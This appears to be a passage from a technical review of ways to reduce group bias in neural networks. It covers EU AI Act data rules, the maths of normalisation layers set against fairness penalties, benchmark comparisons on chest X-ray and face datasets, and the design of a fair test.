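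In the EU, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also secure the data, restrict access, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not special categories, so they fall under the ordinary data protection rules.

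These conditions suit a layer that uses group labels only in training, since the provider can delete the labels afterwards. They suit FairAdaBN and Metadata Normalization less well, because both would need the ethnic origin of every new person for as long as the system runs. The article does not mention normalisation layers, so this is an interpretation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them, so developers need to check these conditions against the current text.

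Guessing the missing label may also breach Article 5 of the Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. A developer could probably rely on that exception to annotate training photographs, but not to infer each new person's race from their face so that a layer can choose the right statistics.

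## How the layers compare with fairness penalties in the loss

A fairness penalty needs group labels only during training, so it avoids most of the problems of asking for a person's group when a decision is made. Training then minimises

task loss + λ · penalty

where the task loss scores the prediction errors and the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### The main penalties

Let sᵢ be the network's score for person i, pᵢ the probability computed from that score, and aᵢ a marker that is 1 in group A and 0 in group B. A bar means the average over the m people in the batch. The covariance penalty is

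( (1/m) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) )²

With two groups, the covariance equals ā(1 − ā) times the difference between the groups' average scores, so the penalty depends on group sizes. For the same difference in scores, it is almost eight times weaker when one group makes up 10% of the batch than when the groups are equal in size. A value of λ that works on one dataset can therefore be far too small for another. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that the penalty also controls only linear dependence. For example, if scores are high for both the young and the old, their covariance with age can be zero.

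The smoothed demographic parity gap is

| average p in group A − average p in group B |

The penalty uses probabilities because the real gap is calculated from yes-or-no decisions, which do not change smoothly with the weights. If the difference between the groups' average probabilities is computed only over people with positive labels, it penalises the equal opportunity gap. Adding the same difference for people with negative labels penalises the equalised odds gap.

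An adversary is a second network that tries to guess the group from the main network's features or output. If qᵢ is the probability it gives to group A, the penalty is

(1/m) Σ [ aᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) ]

The average log-probability that the adversary gives the correct group is 0 if it is always right and certain, and −0.69 if it can only guess between two equal groups. Training adjusts the adversary to raise this number and the main network to lower it. A non-linear adversary can also detect differences that remain when the group means are equal.

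Finally, a penalty can use the distance between the groups' mean features,

‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²

which is the closest equivalent to a layer that subtracts group means.

### How each one changes the earlier weights

Take a centring layer, which subtracts each group's mean from a feature. Kose and Shen write the subtraction for group g as a matrix,

N(g) = I − (1/n(g)) e(g) e(g)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, n(g) is the number of members, and e(g) is a column with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. With P = N(A) N(B), the layer turns the column of feature values f into Pf. P is symmetric, so the chain rule gives

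gradient at the layer's input = P · gradient at its output

Each person's gradient therefore loses the average gradient of that person's group on the way back. If the gradients for the four members of group A are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the earlier layers receive 2, 0, 0 and −2. These add up to zero, so they do not push the group as a whole up or down. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or compress the group's values.)

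The layer's output has equal group means whatever the earlier weights do, so closing the gap at its input cannot lower the loss. In the running example, the group means could stay at 5 and 2.5 throughout training, though they may drift because the same weights affect many things. If someone then removes the layer and the next layer has a weight of w on this feature, the groups' average scores will differ by 2.5w. GroupMixNorm is an exception, because its random mixing probably trains the network to shrink the gap before the layer is removed.

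A penalty of λ(μ(A) − μ(B))² on the same feature has these gradients:

2λ(μ(A) − μ(B)) / n(A) for each member of A

−2λ(μ(A) − μ(B)) / n(B) for each member of B

With λ = 1, the gradient is 1.25 for everyone in A and −1.25 for everyone in B. If training could move the feature values directly, a step of 0.4 would lower A by 0.5 and raise B by 0.5, shrinking the gap from 2.5 to 1.5. The centring layer filters out this kind of gradient. The penalty changes the earlier weights, so the finished network doesn't need an extra layer or the person's group.

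A penalty on group means has no effect if it is measured immediately after a full centring layer, because the layer has already made the means equal. When combining the two, it therefore makes sense to measure the penalty before the layer. Kose and Shen measure theirs after the layer, but it still has an effect because their layer's learned parameters can make the group means differ again.

Vento and colleagues describe Metadata Normalization as a constraint on training: the network minimises its task loss given that the regression always fits the features as well as possible. A penalty instead puts a price on the gap. Suppose that the score depends on one feature, that w₀ is its best weight for the task, and that using another weight w adds c(w − w₀)² to the task loss. If the feature's group means differ by Δ, the penalty on the score is λw²Δ², and the best compromise is

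w = w₀ / (1 + λΔ²/c)

When λΔ² = c, the gap in the score halves, and the task loss rises by a quarter of the increase that dropping the feature would cause. When λΔ² = 9c, a tenth of the gap remains, and the task loss rises by 81% of that increase. The gap never reaches zero, and removing the second half of it raises the task loss three times as much as removing the first.

A centring layer can close this gap completely and still use the differences within each group, because it takes each person's group as an input. A network trained with a penalty usually has to apply the same weights to everyone. It may still close the gap with little loss of accuracy if it can replace the feature with others that differ less between groups.

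### Control, targets and tuning

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments in *FFB* with methods that act through the loss. Larger penalty weights generally gave smaller gaps between groups, so a developer can try several weights and pick a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The exception was training against an adversary that sees the predictions, which gave scattered results with no clear trade-off curve. A penalty based on the dependence measure HSIC gave the best trade-off overall, though it did less well on images.

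A layer without learned parameters gives only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so a developer who finds the loss of accuracy too large has no setting to adjust. The layer could instead subtract a fixed fraction α of each group's mean, which would leave 1 − α of the gap between the means. FairNorm uses such a fraction, but it is learned during training rather than set by the developer.

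Penalties also let the designer choose which fairness gap to reduce. Because the true labels are available during training, a penalty can be defined directly on the equal opportunity gap, whereas a layer matches feature statistics and affects that gap only indirectly. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, a gap penalty raised the equalised odds score on CelebA from 81.9 to 93.9, where higher is fairer, and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. An adversarial method left both almost unchanged, at 81.2 and 86.6%.

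This flexibility requires tuning. Han and colleagues used 14,428 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), or about 19 minutes per run. At that rate, trying ten penalty weights with ten random seeds each takes about 32 GPU hours, compared with about three for a layer with nothing to tune. In practice, a layer also involves choices, such as where to put it and how to sample the batches. Group means and simple penalties add little computation to each training step, but an adversary requires training a second network.

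Adversaries are also awkward with several attributes, because each attribute needs its own adversary. Metadata Normalization uses a regression, which handles another attribute by adding a column. In brain scan experiments by Vento and colleagues with three metadata variables, the correlation between the outputs and age was 0.43 to 0.49 for the plain network, 0.38 to 0.54 with adversarial training, and 0.19 to 0.24 with Metadata Normalization.

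### FairAdaBN beside three penalty methods

Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) provide the most useful independent comparison in *FairREAD*. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, to detect four conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and fractures. Sex, age and race, each split into two categories, gave eight groups. They removed some images to widen the differences in base rates to roughly 10 to 16 percentage points.

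They compared FairAdaBN with an adversary on the features, an adversary on the output, and an orthogonality method. The orthogonality method trains a separate network to recognise the groups, then penalises overlap between that network's features and the main network's. One of its two penalties is

Σ over features j of ‖Sᵀzⱼ‖² / ‖zⱼ‖²

Here zⱼ is the column of feature j's values over all patients, and S holds the main patterns across patients in the group-recognising features. Each term is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to those patterns and 1 if it consists entirely of them.

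FairREAD uses an adversary and orthogonality penalties to remove group information from the image features. It then adds the patient's group back through a scale and a shift. The table gives averages, in percent, over the four conditions and five training runs. The last column also includes the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | AUC | AUC gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.9 | 9.6 | 16.8 ± 1.2 |
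| Adversary on features | 79.1 | 9.4 | 15.4 ± 2.4 |
| Adversary on output | 82.0 | 8.6 | 17.3 ± 1.3 |
| Orthogonality penalties | 78.8 | 9.2 | 16.2 ± 1.3 |
| FairAdaBN | 82.6 | 9.1 | 14.1 ± 1.2 |
| FairREAD | 83.9 | 7.6 | 12.9 ± 0.9 |

FairAdaBN had a smaller equalised odds gap than the three penalty methods and a slightly higher AUC than plain training. The gap narrowed for three conditions and stayed about the same for fluid around the lungs. Gao and colleagues describe their version as separate batch normalisation for each group and do not mention FairAdaBN's penalty on predictions, so they may have tested the layer alone. FairAdaBN and FairREAD are the only methods here whose networks receive the patient's group, which could explain their advantage better than any removal of group information.

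Changing the rule for choosing cut-offs shifts FairREAD's equalised odds gap about as much as the methods in the table differ from one another. Gao and colleagues gave every method a separate cut-off for each group, chosen to bring the true positive and true negative rates within the group as close together as possible. With two other standard rules, FairREAD's gap was 15.5 or 17.6 instead of 12.9. Gao and colleagues also searched up to 84 combinations of settings for FairREAD and describe no such search for the other methods.

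FairAdaBN did much worse when the networks trained for two of the conditions were tested on MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection of X-rays. Each cell gives AUC, then the equalised odds gap.

| Method | Enlarged heart | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.7 / 47.1 | 90.4 / 30.4 |
| Adversary on features | 77.2 / 35.9 | 89.9 / 25.4 |
| Adversary on output | 77.0 / 38.0 | 91.0 / 22.9 |
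| Orthogonality penalties | 79.8 / 39.5 | 90.5 / 19.3 |
| FairAdaBN | 65.9 / 53.6 | 84.6 / 26.8 |
| FairREAD | 79.0 / 37.8 | 91.1 / 16.6 |

FairAdaBN had the lowest AUC for both conditions, and for enlarged hearts its gap was wider than with plain training. All three penalty methods narrowed the gap for both conditions. FairAdaBN may have fitted the original data too closely because it has separate statistics and parameters for eight groups, especially the smaller ones, but the paper does not test this. Recomputing each group's statistics on X-rays from the new source might help, and would require the patients' groups but not their diagnoses. This isn't possible for a network trained with a penalty, because it has no group statistics.

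At least one layer transfers well. Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial images containing an unwanted clue, then weakened the clue in the test images until it was gone. Their recursive regression layer kept its accuracy throughout. An adversarial method and the penalty version of Metadata Normalization worked when the clue was somewhat weaker but failed once it was absent.

### Other recent tests

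No broad benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare any of the named layers with tuned penalties. The 2026 benchmark with the CelebA results above covers 14 training methods, but none is a normalisation layer, and *FFB* doesn't include any either. The layers appear mainly as baselines in papers that propose other methods.

One such paper, *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), proposes a network with separate convolutions that specialise in different groups. The figures below are F1 and then the equalised odds gap for skin diagnosis, both in percent.

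| Method | Fitzpatrick-17k, by skin tone | ISIC 2019, by age |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.8 / 18.0 | 74.1 / 7.8 |
| FairAdaBN | 45.6 / 17.1 | 72.5 / 6.0 |
| Separate classifiers on shared features | 47.2 / 16.3 | 74.3 / 5.1 |
| The proposed network | 50.2 / 15.4 | 76.7 / 4.6 |

FairAdaBN narrowed the gap but lost some accuracy, as its designers had also found. Separate classifiers were more accurate and fairer, and they required a much simpler change to the network. The table gives no margins of error and does not include a fairness penalty among the methods it compares.

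Shah and colleagues also compared their regression layer with an adversarial network on real images. On the children's brain scans, the layer was more accurate (85.1% against 81.6%), and its features depended less on puberty in both sexes. On skin lesions, the adversarial network was more accurate (72.5% against 69.2%), but its features depended slightly more on age.

### A layer that limits the gap in the output

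*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, by Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, offers a layer with an adjustable target. It takes the raw scores z for a batch and finds the closest scores p that respect a chosen limit ε:

minimise Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

subject to | average p in A − average p in B | ≤ ε

If the values in the running example were scores and ε were 0.5, the layer would have to remove 2 from the gap of 2.5. The smallest change that does this is to lower everyone in A by 1 and raise everyone in B by 1, which gives averages of 4 and 3.5. With ε = 0 and two groups, the layer moves both averages to the overall average. This is the same as residualising the score on group membership and adding back the overall average, so the layer is closely related to Metadata Normalization.

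When the limit is active, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would change the gap and passes on the rest. The raw gap can therefore remain in the network, so the layer has to stay at deployment and needs each person's group as an input.

Troxell and colleagues guarantee the limit within each batch. Over many batches, the overall gap is at most

ε + d · R · (1/π + 1/(1 − π))

where π is one group's overall share, d is the furthest that its share in any batch strays from π, and R is the largest average score, ignoring sign, of either group in any batch. With equal groups, batch shares between 40% and 60% and R = 1, the extra term is 0.4, so the bound is of little use unless every batch has nearly the same mix. For small batches, they offer the running correction that limits the average gap over time. Their proof gives a possible excess that shrinks with the fourth root of the number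 of batches, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Both guarantees concern average scores, and decisions can still differ between groups.

Accuracy depends heavily on how many people the model judges at once. These percentages are for detecting smiles in CelebA and deciding whether someone is over 30 in FairFace, both collections of faces.

| Task and network | 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
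|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 76.5 | 77.8 | | 82.7 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | |
| Smile, vision transformer | 76.7 | 78.3 | | 83.2 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 89.4 | |
| Over 30, ResNet-18 | | | 59.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| Over 30, vision transformer | | | 58.7 | 60.6 | 71.7 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 |

The second task has 14 groups, so a batch of 14 contains one person from each. Making the group averages equal therefore gives all 14 people nearly the same score. About 55% of people have the more common label, so even the best single answer for each batch would be right only about 61% of the time. The running correction barely helped, with accuracy within 2 points of these figures.

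Training with the layer in place worked better than adding it afterwards. With batches large enough for the limit to do little harm, ResNet-18 detected smiles with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary network whose scores were corrected only after training. The paper does not report the accuracy of an uncorrected network, so the total loss of accuracy from the limit is unknown.

The comparison with penalties is unfair, although it shows a far larger gap. On both image tasks, networks trained with a penalty did no better than giving everyone the same answer, at about 50% and 55%. Troxell and colleagues required the groups' average scores to differ by no more than 0.001 for smiles and 0.0001 for age. If scores had a standard deviation of 1 and each of two groups had 10,000 test images, chance would typically produce a difference of 0.014. The layer can correct such differences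 because it is given the groups in the test batch, whereas a penalty can remove them only by making everyone's scores nearly identical.

But penalties also missed looser targets. On artificial regression data, networks with a tuned penalty exceeded a limit of 0.05 in 11 cases when batches held 2,000 people. In seven of those cases, the gap was about seven times the limit or more.

### What a fair test would need

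The basic experiment compares a plain network with versions that add the layer, the penalty, or both. Separate tests matter because FairAdaBN narrowed the gap substantially only with its penalty, and the penalty accounted for nearly all of FairNorm's improvement on one dataset. The plain version should have ordinary batch normalisation where other versions have the fairness layer. A further version with randomly assigned groups would show how much of any gain comes from the extra noise or parameters.

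All versions being compared need the same access to group labels. If the layer receives each person's group at deployment, the network trained with the penalty should also receive it as an input, and the same rule should set the cut-offs for every method. Otherwise the test partly measures the value of knowing the group. Batch size and sampling should also match, since balanced sampling can improve fairness by itself.

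A comparison should test the penalty at a range of weights, from λ = 0 to one that nearly closes the gap between groups, and plot fairness against accuracy. A layer that gives a single point on this plot is worth having if the penalty cannot match its fairness at the same accuracy. Subtracting different fixed fractions of the group means would give the layer a curve too. Each method should get the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings, using only validation data.

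Many published comparisons have too few runs. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, detecting a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time takes about 36 runs per setting. With eight penalty weights, the four versions require 18 settings and 648 runs, or about 210 GPU hours per dataset at the average speed in Han and colleagues' experiments. They also found that fairness fluctuates more than accuracy during training, so researchers should fix the stopping rule in advance.

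Some datasets are unsuitable because ordinary networks show hardly any gap between groups on them. Han and colleagues trained such networks ten times on each of their datasets. For race in one large set of US census records, the demographic parity gap was 1.35 points with a standard deviation of 1.17. For sex in Adult, it was 16.67 points with a standard deviation of 0.69, which leaves room to measure an improvement. At least one test set should come from another source, because FairAdaBN performed so differently on the two X-ray collections.

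Recording the gap at the layer's input in the same runs could test the gradient argument. Much of that gap should remain at the end of training with a centring layer alone. Adding a penalty at the same point should shrink it, so removing the layer afterwards should do much less harm.
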